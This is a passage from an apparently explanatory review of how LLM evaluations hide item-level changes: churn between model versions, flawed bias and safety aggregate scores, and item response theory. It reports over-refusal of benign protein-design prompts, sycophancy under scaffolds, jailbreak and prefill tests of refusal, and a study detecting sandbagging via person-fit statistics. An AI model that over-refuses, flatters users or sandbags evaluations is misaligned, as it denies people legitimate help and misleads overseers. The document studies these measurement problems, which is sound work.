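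The number of runs needed is another obstacle. Angell and colleagues generated more than three million responses per model, and a request with no harmful response in 10,000 runs could still have a failure probability of 0.03%. They matched the results of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer responses by using importance sampling, which draws responses from a source in which failures are more common and then gives those failures less weight to compensate. The weights depend on the probability that the tested model would have produced each response, which outside evaluators of a closed model often cannot obtain.

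Even a precise estimate of failure probability applies to only one wording of a request. Angell and colleagues found that innocent rewrites of a request could change its failure probability by several orders of magnitude. An evaluator with a budget of 10,000 runs may therefore learn more about a danger from 100 runs of each of 100 wordings than from 10,000 runs of one. However, 100 runs without a failure can only show that a wording's failure probability is probably below 3%.

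## Gains and losses between versions and conditions

When developers update a model, they usually check whether its average score went up. A two-point rise can come from a slight improvement on every item, a large improvement on a few, or many gains and almost as many losses. The average is the same in all three cases, but some of a user's prompts that worked before the update may no longer work. The same problem arises when the model stays the same but its conditions change, for example when someone adds text to the prompt.

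### Net change, churn and negative flips

Suppose an old model passes 80 of 100 items and its successor passes 84. The new model may have fixed 12 of the old failures and failed 8 items that the old one passed. The net change is +4 points, and the churn, the share of items that changed in either direction, is 20%. With one run per item, G gains and L losses among n items,

- net change = (G − L)/n
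- churn = (G + L)/n

Churn exceeds the size of the net change by twice the smaller of G and L, just as mean absolute error exceeds mean error. With repeated runs, churn is the share of items whose pass probability changes, and the evaluator must decide how large a change counts.

The eight losses are negative flips, items that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020), a computer vision paper, defined the negative flip rate as their share of all items, which is 8% here. *Measuring and Reducing Model Update Regression in Structured Prediction for NLP* (2022) noted that this rate cannot exceed the new model's error rate, which makes it hard to compare updates of weak and strong models. It proposed dividing the negative flip rate by that error rate. In the example, 8 of the new model's 16 errors are negative flips, so the update caused half of them.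 *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) extended the idea to updates that make a classifier less robust to attack.

Researchers use different denominators. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, count negative flips as a share of the items that the old model got right, which gives 8/80, or 10%. Similarly, the main safety metric in *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) is the share of previously refused prompts that a model answers after compression, so prompts that the model never refused don't lower the percentage. On harmless prompts, the negative flips are new refusals.

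Most of this work uses one answer per item. That suits a classifier that always gives the same answer, but a language model's answers to some items change by chance, which creates the noise floor described in the previous section.

### Three OpenAI upgrades, item by item

In *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, Xu and Wu (2026) ran 900 items 50 times each on GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol to separate real changes from chance. They studied the upgrades from 5.4 to 5.5, from 5.5 to Sol, and directly from 5.4 to Sol. The items came from three public benchmarks: 500 graduate-level questions from SuperGPQA, 100 olympiad problems from the hard set of Omni-MATH, and 300 prompts from IFBench that test whether a model follows instructions exactly. They kept all settings the same for the three models and collected 135,000 responses in July and August 2026.

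An item counted as reliably better or worse only if its pass rate changed by at least 20 points and the difference was statistically significant under Fisher's exact test. The test takes an item's 100 runs, 50 from each model, and calculates how often a random division into two groups of 50 would be at least as uneven as the real one. Hundreds of such tests will produce some false alarms, so the Benjamini–Hochberg correction tightened the cut-off until, on average, at most 5% of the flagged items were false alarms. An item counted as "practically equivalent" if the 95% confidence interval for its change lay entirely between −20 and +20 points. All other items were inconclusive.

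The rule is strict. If an item goes from 25 passes in 50 runs to 35, its pass rate rises by 20 points, but chance alone would produce a gap that large about 7% of the time. After the correction, an item that starts at 50% has to move by nearly 30 points to count as a gain or loss.

| Upgrade | Benchmark | Net change (points) | Reliably better | Reliably worse | Equivalent | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
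| 5.4 to 5.5 | SuperGPQA | +2.3 | 8.2% | 5.0% | 77.0% | 9.8% |
| 5.4 to 5.5 | Omni-MATH hard | +7.3 | 17.0% | 6.0% | 59.0% | 18.0% |
| 5.4 to 5.5 | IFBench | +1.9 | 11.3% | 8.3% | 55.7% | 24.7% |
| 5.5 to Sol | SuperGPQA | +1.4 | 7.6% | 4.4% | 80.4% | 7.6% |
| 5.5 to Sol | Omni-MATH hard | −4.1 | 9.0% | 15.0% | 67.0% | 9.0% |
| 5.5 to Sol | IFBench | −3.9 | 6.7% | 13.3% | 57.0% | 23.0% |
| 5.4 to Sol | SuperGPQA | +3.8 | 10.8% | 4.8% | 76.8% | 7.6% |
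| 5.4 to Sol | Omni-MATH hard | +3.2 | 10.0% | 5.0% | 70.0% | 15.0% |
| 5.4 to Sol | IFBench | −2.0 | 10.7% | 13.3% | 54.3% | 21.7% |

All nine comparisons showed both reliable gains and reliable losses. In the six where the mean rose, 4.4% to 8.3% of the items reliably worsened. In the three where it fell, 6.7% to 10.7% reliably improved.

In the last row, the average over 300 prompts fell by 2.0 points, the same drop as if six prompts had gone from always passing to always failing. Reliable changes occurred in both directions: 40 prompts got worse and 32 got better. Another 163 stayed practically the same, and 65 were inconclusive. A company that moved from GPT-5.4 to Sol based on the average would have expected a slight decline but seen a noticeable change on about a quarter of the prompts.

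Changes can also reverse from one upgrade to the next. On Omni-MATH hard, 23% of problems changed reliably between 5.4 and 5.5, and 24% between 5.5 and Sol, but only 15% between 5.4 and Sol, so some problems must have changed and then changed back.

Xu and Wu checked their rule with a permutation test. For each item, they pooled the 100 results from the two models and randomly relabelled 50 as "old" and 50 as "new". This removes any real difference between the versions but keeps the item's overall pass rate. They shuffled and reclassified the items 1,000 times for each comparison. In all nine comparisons, the 95th percentile of the share of "changed" items was 0.0% in the shuffled data, compared with 12% to 24% of items in the real data.

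A 95th percentile of zero is expected from a correctly working procedure, because when nothing has changed, the Benjamini–Hochberg correction already limits the chance of even one false alarm to about 5%. Some of the flagged changes may still be false. The correction allows up to 5% false alarms, or about 23 of the 457 reliable changes in the nine comparisons. Even if all 23 were losses in the six comparisons where the mean rose, most of the losses there would remain.

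Xu and Wu also compared one randomly drawn run per item from each model, which was a much less accurate way to detect changes. Of the 457 reliable changes, 207 appeared as flips in the right direction, 18 appeared as flips in the wrong direction, and 232 did not appear at all. Only about half of the 396 flips matched a reliable change. In the IFBench comparison between 5.4 and Sol, the single runs showed 32 gains and 31 losses, so a developer with one run per prompt would have seen a tiny improvement instead of a decline.

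### Headroom and format failures

Xu and Wu chose benchmarks on which change was easy to see. They screened 11 candidates with 30 items each, looking for items that at least one of the three models passed between 10% and 90% of the time. To qualify, a benchmark needed at least 35% of its items to meet that criterion. The share was 7% for MMLU-Pro and 27% for both GPQA Diamond and IFEval, so all three were excluded. The churn of 12% to 24% is therefore an estimate for benchmarks with many items that a model passes only some of the time, and an evaluator should expect less churn on a benchmark that the models nearly always pass. But the selection does not favour losses over gains, so it can't explain why both appeared every time.

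Format failures are a more serious objection for one benchmark, IFBench. It has a strict score and a loose one, which ignores certain surface features of the format before checking whether the response followed the instructions. Between GPT-5.5 and Sol, the strict score fell by 3.9 points and the loose score by only 0.04, so nearly all of the decline in the average came from format. Whether that counts as a failure depends on the user. A program that reads the model's output may break when the format is slightly wrong, while a person would hardly notice. The loose score is also an average, so its near-zero change could conceal offsetting gains and losses. Format failures were too rare on the other two benchmarks to account for the losses there.

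All three models come from one company, and a change of less than 20 points never counted as reliable. Such changes could matter a great deal in safety work. For example, a rise in failure probability from 1% to 5% on a dangerous request would be classed as "equivalent" or "inconclusive".

### The reliable change index

Cacioli (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, had already found two-way changes in smaller models, using a method from clinical psychology. Therapists face a similar question when a patient's score on a depression questionnaire improves by a few points. In 1991, Jacobson and Truax proposed dividing the change by the error that one would expect from the questionnaire itself. Cacioli treats each benchmark item as a patient and repeated runs as repeated measurements. If p₁ and p₂ are the item's pass rates on the old and new versions,

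RCI = (p₂ − p₁) / S_diff

S_diff = √(SEM₁² + SEM₂²)

SEM = SD × √(1 − r)

SD is the standard deviation of the pass rates across items. The repeatability r comes from randomly splitting the runs into halves and correlating the results. An index above 1.96 counts as a reliable gain and one below −1.96 as a reliable loss.

Cacioli ran four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters ten times each on 2,000 MMLU-Pro questions, 500 each from physics, law, psychology and economics. Accuracy rose from 37.0% for Llama 3 to 38.6% for Llama 3.1, and from 44.9% for Qwen 2.5 to 47.7% for Qwen 3. The reported churn was 21.3% for Llama and 28.0% for Qwen. Among the questions that changed, the median change in pass rate was 50 percentage points for Llama and 90 for Qwen.

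This index is much more lenient than Xu and Wu's rule. The smallest reliable change was 16.7 points for Llama and 10.7 for Qwen. Since ten runs can only give pass rates in steps of 10 points, a difference of two passes was enough for both. An unchanged item with a 50% pass probability will differ by at least two passes about half the time. The threshold is low because S_diff averages over all the items, including the 52% for Llama and 67% for Qwen that were always right or always wrong in both versions. Cacioli also tried estimating the error separately for each level of difficulty, which counted even more changes as reliable, but ten runs are few for any item with a pass rate near 50%.

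### What chance could explain

In a permutation test that shuffled the version labels, Qwen's 306 gains slightly exceeded the 95th percentile of the shuffled data (299), but Cacioli accepts that chance could explain its 254 losses.

The losses could still be real even though they don't exceed the chance level of 299. Cacioli appears to have calculated that level by randomly swapping each item's two whole blocks of ten runs, which gives almost exactly 299. Swapping whole blocks keeps the size of every change and randomises only its direction. On average, half of the 560 changes then become gains and half become losses, and the number in a given direction exceeds 299 only about one time in 20. Because there are only 560 changes, gains and losses can't both exceed 299, however real they are. Xu and Wu shuffled single runs instead, which does test whether the changes are larger than chance. The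 size of the Qwen changes is better evidence that many of them were real, because an item whose underlying pass rate is unchanged almost never goes from ten passes to one.

The Llama counts need more caution because they are inconsistent. A churn of 21.3% means 426 items, with 220 gains and 206 losses. But Cacioli's breakdown of the same data, after removing the items that never varied, has 321 gains and 270 losses. Only the breakdown's two counts exceed the chance level of 229.

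Another possible explanation is regression toward the middle. An item that the old model always fails can only improve, and one that it always passes can only get worse. Among the Llama items that the old model passed at most 20% of the time, 163 reliably improved and none worsened. Among those it passed at least 80% of the time, 105 worsened and none improved. Part of this pattern comes from the way Cacioli removed items. An item that the old model always failed stayed in the analysis only if the new model passed it at least once, so every remaining item of this kind had to show a gain.

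Cacioli replies that regression would affect all subjects alike, yet Llama 3.1 had more losses than gains in physics, and Qwen 3 did in law. This suggests that the updates had real effects on particular subjects, but it doesn't show how many of the individual changes were real. Regression can also mean two things. An item may pass ten times out of ten by luck and later fall back to its true rate, which hasn't changed. But if an item's true pass probability drops from 95% to 40%, the loss is real for anyone who depends on it, even though the item had more room to fall than to rise. More runs can distinguish the two cases, and luck explains much less of what Xu and Wu found with 50 runs per model.

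Cacioli also compared the Llama results with single runs at temperature 0. Of 425 reliably changed items, 179 (42%) showed no flip in the single runs. Of the 329 flips that did appear, 83 (25%) were on items with no reliable change. Those 83 are about 5% of all unchanged items, not 25% as Cacioli states. The index itself also flags many unchanged items, so the 42% measures disagreement between two imperfect methods, and some of the "missed" changes may not have been real. Using a stricter rule, Xu and Wu also found many missed changes, 232 of 457 (51%).

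### Irrelevant text before a question

Gains and losses can offset each other even when the model doesn't change. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, put meaningless text in front of benchmark questions and measured the effect on eight models. The text consisted of random strings of letters, about 10,000 tokens (word pieces) long. Each model answered each question 20 times without the text, and twice with each of ten different texts. If Δᵢ is the pass rate on question i with the text minus the pass rate without it, and there are N questions,

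- mean change = (1/N) Σ Δᵢ
- instability = (1/N) Σ |Δᵢ|
- worst-tail degradation = −(mean of Δᵢ over the worst 10% of questions)

Instability counts both gains and losses. Worst-tail degradation covers only the questions with the largest losses, so results on other questions can't dilute them. Zhang and colleagues estimated each metric's noise floor by comparing runs without added text with each other, then subtracted it from the metric.

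| Model | Benchmark | Pass rate without text | Mean change (points) | Instability | Worst-tail degradation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | MMLU-Pro | 80.2% | +0.3 | 2.4 | 10.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | MMLU-Pro | 78.0% | 0.0 | 4.3 | 19.7 |
| Grok 4.20 | MMLU-Pro | 67.9% | +0.1 | 5.4 | 21.4 |
| Mistral Large 3 | GPQA | 50.7% | −3.0 | 11.3 | 53.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | GPQA | 57.2% | +8.5 | 13.6 | 21.5 |
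| gpt-oss-120b | GPQA | 63.4% | −2.1 | 1.2 | 8.5 |

GPT-4.1's average on MMLU-Pro didn't change, but its pass rate on the worst-affected tenth of the questions fell by about 20 points, and gains on other questions made up the difference. Mistral Large 3 had the largest fall of this kind, 53.2 points on about 19 of the 190 GPQA questions.

Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite had the highest instability, 13.6 points, but it is a weaker example because its average rose by 8.5 points. More than half of its instability was therefore a net improvement, which would have been visible in the ordinary score.

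The last row shows that subtracting a noise floor can remove too much. gpt-oss-120b has an instability of 1.2 and a mean change of −2.1, but an average absolute change can't be smaller than the size of the average change. For worst-tail degradation, Zhang and colleagues also tried a better method, using half of the runs to select the worst questions and the other half to measure them. This raised the figure for Mistral Large 3 to 61.7 (95% confidence interval 40.0 to 74.8), so luck in the selection does not explain the large fall.

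A low score on either metric can also mean that a model had few correct answers to lose. GPT-4.1 had an instability of only 1.0 on Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard benchmark, but its initial accuracy was just 3.8%.

The main tests switched reasoning off or set it as low as possible, which probably makes the models look less stable than they are in normal use. Asking GPT-4.1 to reason step by step reduced its instability on MMLU-Pro from 4.3 to 1.3 and its worst-tail degradation from 19.7 to 6.4. More reasoning did not eliminate the problem. Random letters are unusual in a prompt, but web pages and earlier questions and answers had similar effects, and ten tokens of nonsense were enough to cause some instability.

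Rewording a question can have a similar effect. In the paraphrase experiments by Faghih and colleagues, up to 47% of the sets of equivalent questions received conflicting labels.

### Which items change

The added text mostly caused different models to get different questions wrong. On MMLU-Pro, the average correlation between two models' changes was 0.00. Noise could push this correlation toward zero, so Zhang and colleagues compared each model's changes across two halves of the runs. The average correlation between halves was 0.73, so the changes were repeatable for each model but differed between models. Cacioli found a similar pattern for updates, with a correlation of only 0.11 between the items that changed for Llama and for Qwen. A list of fragile test cases from one model therefore poorly predicts which cases will be fragile for another.

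A model's own uncertainty helps a little in predicting which results will change between versions. Zhang and colleagues found that questions with a pass rate near 50% tended to change more (a correlation of 0.21), but uncertainty did not indicate whether results would improve or worsen. Sheng and Lu tried to predict negative flips, where the new model fails a question the old one got right, for updates of open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The new model's confidence worked best on multiple-choice questions and simple mathematics. On harder mathematics and code, comparing the probabilities that the two versions gave to the same answer helped more often. No signal was best for every update. Sheng and Lu suggest sending the questions most at risk back to the old model, which works only while that model is available.

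### Safety prompts

All these studies tested knowledge and skill. A well-trained model refuses a plainly harmful request nearly every time, before and after an update, so churn on such requests may be lower than on olympiad mathematics. Responses to borderline requests and attacks can vary more, as Larsen's repeated runs showed even for a single version of a model. As of December 2026, no published study appears to have applied Xu and Wu's full design, with many runs per item and a test for reliable change in both directions, to safety prompts.

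Many safety comparisons between model versions report only overall rates. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) found that misbehaviour decreased in five of nine successor models and increased in the other four, by 22.8 points for Grok. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) reports fewer default refusals from newer GPT and Claude models but more from a newer Qwen model. Neither result shows how many scenarios or prompts changed in the opposite direction to the overall rate.

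*Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares nine aspects of emotional support. From GPT-4.1 to GPT-5, the score for knowing when not to give advice fell by 2.44 on a ten-point scale, while the average of all nine fell by 0.32. Averaging mainly diluted the large drop, since the other eight scores fell by only about 0.05 on average.

The closest match to an item-level study concerns quantization, which stores a model's weights with fewer bits so that the model fits on a laptop or phone. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, compared 8-bit and 4-bit copies of three small models with the 16-bit originals on 562 harmful requests. To make refusal harder, Kaya supplied the first eight tokens of a compliant reply and let the model continue. Another language model judged whether the result was harmful.

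| Model | Copy | Prompts whose label changed | Change in harmful rate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 8-bit | 9.6% | +0.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 8-bit | 10.1% | −1.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | 8-bit | 3.0% | −1.2 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 4-bit | 18.0% | +6.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 4-bit | 18.5% | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 4-bit | 8.0% | −1.6 |

For the 4-bit copy of Llama, 104 labels changed, 52 in each direction, and the harmful rate stayed exactly where it was.

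Kaya warns against treating such churn as evidence that compression had a specific effect. The models always chose the most likely next token, and in a check on 100 prompts the same weights always reproduced the same text, so the usual noise floor is zero. But many replies were so close to the boundary between refusing and complying that almost any small disturbance could flip them. Kaya uses the 8-bit copy, which is almost identical to the original, to show how much churn a negligible disturbance causes.

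This is a good argument about the effect of compression in general, but a lost refusal still matters to someone who runs the compressed copy. With only one reply per prompt, we can't tell whether a request's chance of refusal fell from 51% to 49% or from 95% to 5%, and the two cases have very different consequences.

Changes on other prompts were less balanced. The 4-bit Llama was given 400 jailbreak prompts (prompts written to get around a model's refusals) without the start of a reply already written for it. It stopped complying with 54 of them and started complying with 13. It also refused more harmless requests written in the same style.

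*The Privacy and Security Risks of Edge LLM Optimization* (2026) likewise reports more churn than lost safety. In a 4-bit copy of Phi-3.5-mini, 22% of prompts changed between refusal and compliance, while the refusal erosion rate was 10%. Both figures depend on a keyword-based refusal detector, which can count a change of wording as a change of behaviour.

Servers often process several users' requests together, which can slightly alter the arithmetic and occasionally the answer. *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* (Kadadekar, 2026) reports that across 15 models, 159 responses flipped from compliance to refusal and 81 from refusal to compliance. In an earlier test of three small models, however, a manual review confirmed only 17 of 63 apparent flips. Most of the others were scoring mistakes, such as counting a reworded refusal as a flip. The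 corrected flip rate was about 0.16%. Evaluators who count safety flips automatically could therefore report several times as many as occurred.

Some updates change behaviour in only one direction, so no changes cancel out in the overall rate. Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026), in *RefusalBench*, gave three successive versions of Claude Opus the same 141 prompts about protein design, five times each, and took the majority result for each prompt. No results changed between Opus 4.5 and 4.6. Between 4.6 and 4.7, 23 prompts changed from an answer to a refusal and none changed the other way, and the overall refusal rate rose from 75.0% to 90.9%. That rate does not show that 21 of the 23 new refusals were on the benign prompts, which involved ordinary human proteins. The model already refused every prompt in the most dangerous category, so the update increased over-refusal with no measured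 safety gain in that category.

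## Scores that combine opposite failures

The gains and losses in the previous section cancelled when researchers averaged them. Some safety scores subtract one kind of failure from another in the formula itself, and others average tests that reward opposite behaviour.

### A bias score of zero

*BBQ* (2021) is a widely used set of questions about nine kinds of social bias in the United States. Each question has three possible answers. Two name people from different social groups, and the third is "unknown". In an ambiguous item, the text doesn't settle the question, so the right answer is "unknown". For example, it might mention two colleagues, aged 25 and 70, and ask which one forgot a password. A disambiguated item adds the missing fact.

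Suppose a model gives S answers that match the stereotype and A answers that go against it. The bias score for disambiguated items is

bias score = 2S/(S + A) − 1

It runs from −1 to +1, and a positive score means that stereotyped answers are more common. For ambiguous items, the formula also multiplies by the error rate:

bias score = (1 − accuracy) × [2S/(S + A) − 1]

If a model answers 100 ambiguous items with 50 stereotyped and 50 anti-stereotyped choices, the bracket is 2 × 50/100 − 1 = 0, so the model scores 0. A model that correctly answers "unknown" 100 times also scores 0. Researchers often treat these two results as equivalent. *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Language Models* (2026) counts both models as unbiased, and *MASCRDM* (2026) describes any score close to zero as balanced behaviour.

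A model with strong prejudices can also score 0 if they cancel out. This happens if it always picks the stereotyped answer on 50 items about age and always picks the anti-stereotyped answer on 50 items about religion. The usual defence of giving random guessing a 0 is that the score should show which way a model leans, and random guessing leans neither way, but this model leans strongly on both topics.

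Many researchers print accuracy next to the bias score. For ambiguous items, this exposes most of the problem. Every answer other than "unknown" is an error, so 1 − accuracy equals (S + A)/n for n items, and the formula reduces to

bias score = (S − A)/n

The bias score is a mean signed error and the error rate is the corresponding mean absolute error, so together they give the shares of stereotyped and anti-stereotyped answers. With a bias score of 0, each kind makes up 50% of answers if accuracy is 0%, and 1% if accuracy is 98%. *KoBBQ* (2023), a Korean version of the benchmark, stresses that evaluators need both the bias score and the accuracy.

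Even with both numbers, a reader can't tell a model that guesses randomly from one with opposite prejudices about age and religion. The reader needs a separate score for each category, which would be near 0 for the guessing model but +1 and −1 for the prejudiced one.

The simplified formula also requires S and A to come from the ambiguous items. *PakBBQ* (2025) gives a version in which the bracket is the score from the disambiguated items. If a model's answers to disambiguated items are balanced, this version, read literally, also gives it a score of 0 on ambiguous items, even if all its mistakes there are stereotyped. *JBBQ* (2024) warns that using the score from one kind of item for the other can give wrong results, and uses KoBBQ's definitions instead.

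Accuracy is less helpful for disambiguated items. Suppose the right answer matches the stereotype in 50 items and contradicts it in another 50, and two models each make ten mistakes in each half. One model answers "unknown" all 20 times, which is overcautious but favours nobody. The other names the wrong person all 20 times. Both have an accuracy of 80% and a bias score of 0. *Robust Bias Evaluation with FilBBQ* (2026) makes the general point that low accuracy on disambiguated items doesn't show whether the wrong answers were biased. KoBBQ's own score for these items, which subtracts accuracy in one half from accuracy in the other, is also 0 for both models. To distinguish the two models, an evaluator has to publish how often each gave each of the three answers in each half.

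The answer format also matters. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) gave five models the same 60 BBQ questions in two forms. The models answered safely 94.3% of the time when they chose from a list and 99.2% when they wrote their own answers. A language model graded the written answers, so lenient grading may explain part of the gap. In his post about the project, *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding*, Gringras wrote that no major model card he had reviewed stated which format the developer had used.

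### Refusing more to score higher

A mean over several benchmarks can hide a trade-off if the benchmarks reward opposite behaviour. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) looked for such trade-offs in the results of 192 models on eight safety benchmarks, with 5,067 usable items in total.

They used item response theory, a method that exam designers developed to compare people who answer questions of different difficulty. It estimates the chance that a model passes an item from three numbers:

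P(pass) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the item's difficulty and a is the item's discrimination, or how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance of passing. If a is 2, a model one unit above the difficulty passes 88% of the time and a model one unit below passes 12%. If a is 0.5, the figures are 62% and 38%. A computer estimates θ, b and a together from the table of passes and failures.

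"Ability" can be misleading here because it only means a tendency to give the response the benchmark rewards. HarmBench and SORRY-Bench reward refusing harmful requests, while OR-Bench-Hard rewards answering harmless requests that look harmful.

The researchers estimated a separate ability for each benchmark and compared them across the 134 models with complete data. The abilities on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench had a correlation of 0.89, so the two benchmarks measure much the same thing. Their correlations with OR-Bench-Hard were between −0.67 and −0.77, so models that refuse more harmful requests also tend to refuse more harmless ones. This trade-off accounts for roughly 45% to 59% of the variation (the squared correlations), so some models can still do better than others at both refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones.

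A factor analysis, which estimates a few underlying traits that could produce the observed correlations, gave a similar result. One factor explained 47% of the variance in the abilities, two explained 69% and three explained 77%. The researchers named the three factors refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm. HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and the Adversarial Humanities Benchmark are at one end of the refusal strictness factor, and OR-Bench-Hard is at the other. Truthfulness was almost unrelated to strictness, with a correlation of 0.01.

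The third factor is less certain. It rests mainly on AdvBench and Health-ORSC, and its correlation with refusal strictness is 0.65. Those two benchmarks are the only ones in the set that grade responses by searching for particular strings of text, so the factor may partly reflect the grading method. One statistical check supported only two factors, and the researchers say they can't cleanly decide between two and three.

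A plain average of the eight scores is hard to interpret because five of the benchmarks reward refusing harmful requests and only one directly penalises over-refusal. Suppose an update makes a model more cautious, and it gains 5 points on each of the five but loses 25 on OR-Bench-Hard. The average stays the same. If the loss were 20 points, the average would rise, although the model now refuses far more legitimate requests. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues warn that indiscriminate refusal can raise an aggregate safety score in this way.

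The mix of items can also favour the opposite failure, answering prompts that should be refused. Gringras's refusal test combined 375 prompts that a model should answer with 125 that it should refuse. The six models he tested averaged 74.5%, slightly below the 75% that a model would have scored by answering every prompt, however dangerous.

### Unusual patterns behind ordinary scores

Item response theory can also reveal when a model reached an ordinary score in an unusual way. Suppose a benchmark contains an easy item, such as a blatant request for a nerve agent recipe, and a hard one that disguises its purpose. A typical model of a given ability might have a 90% chance of refusing the first and a 10% chance of refusing the second. The probability that it refuses only the blatant request is 0.9 × 0.9 = 81%, and the probability that it refuses only the disguised one is 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%. Both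 patterns score one out of two, because in the second the unexpected pass offsets the unexpected failure.

A person-fit statistic measures how surprising the whole pattern is. A common one, l_z, adds up the logarithms of the probabilities of the observed responses:

l_z = (observed sum − expected sum) / standard deviation of the sum

A very low value means that the responses don't fit the model's estimated ability. In human exams, this can indicate cheating or careless answers.

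Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used this statistic to look for sandbagging, where a model changes its behaviour because it is being evaluated. They told models to be as cautious as possible on every HarmBench item, only in the model's weakest category, or only when a trigger phrase appeared. With the threshold set to wrongly flag 10% of ordinary models, the statistic caught 90% of the runs where the model was cautious in one category and 97% of those with a trigger phrase. It caught only 35% of the runs where the model was cautious on every item, because such a model looks like an ordinary model with a higher ability.

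To catch uniform caution, the researchers compared a model's ability with its own earlier result. This check flagged 84% of the uniformly cautious runs. Together, the two checks caught between 94% and 97% of runs of every kind, but a second check gives an honest model a second chance of being falsely flagged. All these models were following an instruction in their prompt, and a model that had learned in training to hide its behaviour might be harder to catch.

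In the same data, two models with similar scores could still differ widely. For 41 of the 8,911 pairs of models, a 40-item test could not tell the two apart by ability on any benchmark. The models in these pairs still disagreed on a median of 1,052 items, about a fifth of the total. Some of this disagreement must come from ordinary variation between runs, because each model answered each item only once. But a buyer comparing two such models by score would have little idea which requests each one refuses.

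### HarmBench inside HELM Safety

HELM Safety, a leaderboard from Stanford University, averages the results of five benchmarks into one score. In *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) asked whether these benchmarks measure a single tendency to refuse harmful requests. Four of them might, but on three of those, almost every model passed almost every item, and mean pass rates were between 92% and 94%. Only the fourth, HarmBench, with a mean pass rate of 67%, separated the 81 models well enough to analyse.

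Including saturated benchmarks in an average shrinks the differences between models. If two models score the same on four benchmarks and differ by 20 points on HarmBench, their averages across all five differ by only 4 points.

Stewart and colleagues tested whether HarmBench itself measures one thing by hiding a fifth of the responses, fitting item response models to the rest, and predicting the hidden ones. If a single tendency to refuse explained the results, an item response model that gave each language model one ability should predict about as well as one that gave it several. They scored the predictions by log-loss, where lower is better. Log-loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the prediction gave to the actual outcome.

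| Abilities per model | Log-loss |
|---|---|
| One | 0.470 |
| One, with a guessing term for each item | 0.322 |
| Two to ten, without fixed meanings | 0.282 to 0.287 |
| Three, by type of prompt | 0.258 |
| Seven, by type of harm | 0.255 |

The first row makes the case for several abilities look stronger than it is. The result of 0.470 probably reflects a poor fit, because an even simpler model, with one ability and the same discrimination for every item, scored 0.330. The fair comparison is between 0.322 and 0.258, a difference that raises the probability given to the actual outcome on a typical hidden response from about 72% to 77%. The improvement is modest, but it appeared in all five random divisions of the data.

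The three types of prompt are direct harmful requests, harmful requests inside a longer scenario, and requests to reproduce copyrighted text. Abilities on the first two were closely correlated, at 0.785. Ability on copyright requests was less correlated with the other two, at 0.451 and 0.603. Stewart and colleagues suggest that this is because a model can only reproduce a protected text if it memorised it in training. A model that fails to recite a novel may not know it, yet it is scored as if it had refused.

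Without the copyright items, using two abilities instead of one lowered the log-loss only from 0.293 to 0.278. Much of the evidence against a single score therefore seems to come from those items, which make up a quarter of the total.

They also compared models from OpenAI and Anthropic that had the same estimated ability on the whole benchmark. The two groups still differed by more than chance would explain on 13 of the 398 items. When the researchers instead matched models by their ability on the relevant type of prompt, only one item showed such a difference. This drop is consistent with the overall score having matched models with different strengths and weaknesses, but it doesn't rule out real differences between the developers, because the narrower ability estimates use the same responses and can absorb those differences.

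The correlations between HarmBench's parts are all positive, unlike those between HarmBench and OR-Bench-Hard. A model that refuses more of the direct requests tends to do better on the other parts too, so its gains and losses don't systematically cancel. But two models can still reach the same total score with different failures. The study also covered only one pool of models, used language models as graders, and counted anything less than a perfect safety rating as a failure.

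### One scaffold, opposite effects

An average over models can hide opposite effects even when every model takes the same test. Gringras studied scaffolds, programs that break up a task, call a model several times or check its work. He registered his main hypotheses in advance and analysed 60,112 responses from six models on four safety benchmarks, with and without scaffolds.

In one scaffold, map-reduce, the model splits a question into smaller ones, answers each separately, and then combines the results. On a test of sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's opinions, the scaffold seemed to make almost no difference. The average share of answers that resisted the user's opinion rose by 0.4 points, well within chance. But the results varied widely among the five models with usable data.

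| Model | Without scaffold | With map-reduce | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49.0% | 32.2% | −16.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.6% | 30.4% | −4.2 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 32.2% | 33.4% | +1.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 42.5% | 45.8% | +3.3 |
| Llama 4 | 11.0% | 29.8% | +18.8 |
| All five | 33.8% | 34.2% | +0.4 |

The average size of the change, ignoring its direction, was 8.9 points. With about 500 questions per model, chance can easily explain the small changes for Mistral and GPT-5.2 but not the large ones for Opus and Llama.

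Changes in answers to individual questions also cancelled out. Among 2,473 model-question pairs, 336 answers changed from sycophantic to independent and 330 changed the other way. More than a quarter of the answers changed, but the net gain was six independent answers. Gringras collected one answer per question in each condition, so some of these changes are noise.

Part of the reason the same scaffold helped one model and harmed another may be that the smaller questions sometimes repeated the user's political leaning, values or opinions. Gringras found that this happened on 50.4% of questions for Opus but only 25.8% for Llama. Opus resisted the user's opinion 18.7% of the time when these details were repeated, compared with 46.0% when they weren't. However, he found the pattern after the fact, and it doesn't fit every model. DeepSeek repeated such details most often, on 58.0% of questions,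 yet its score fell by only 4.2 points.

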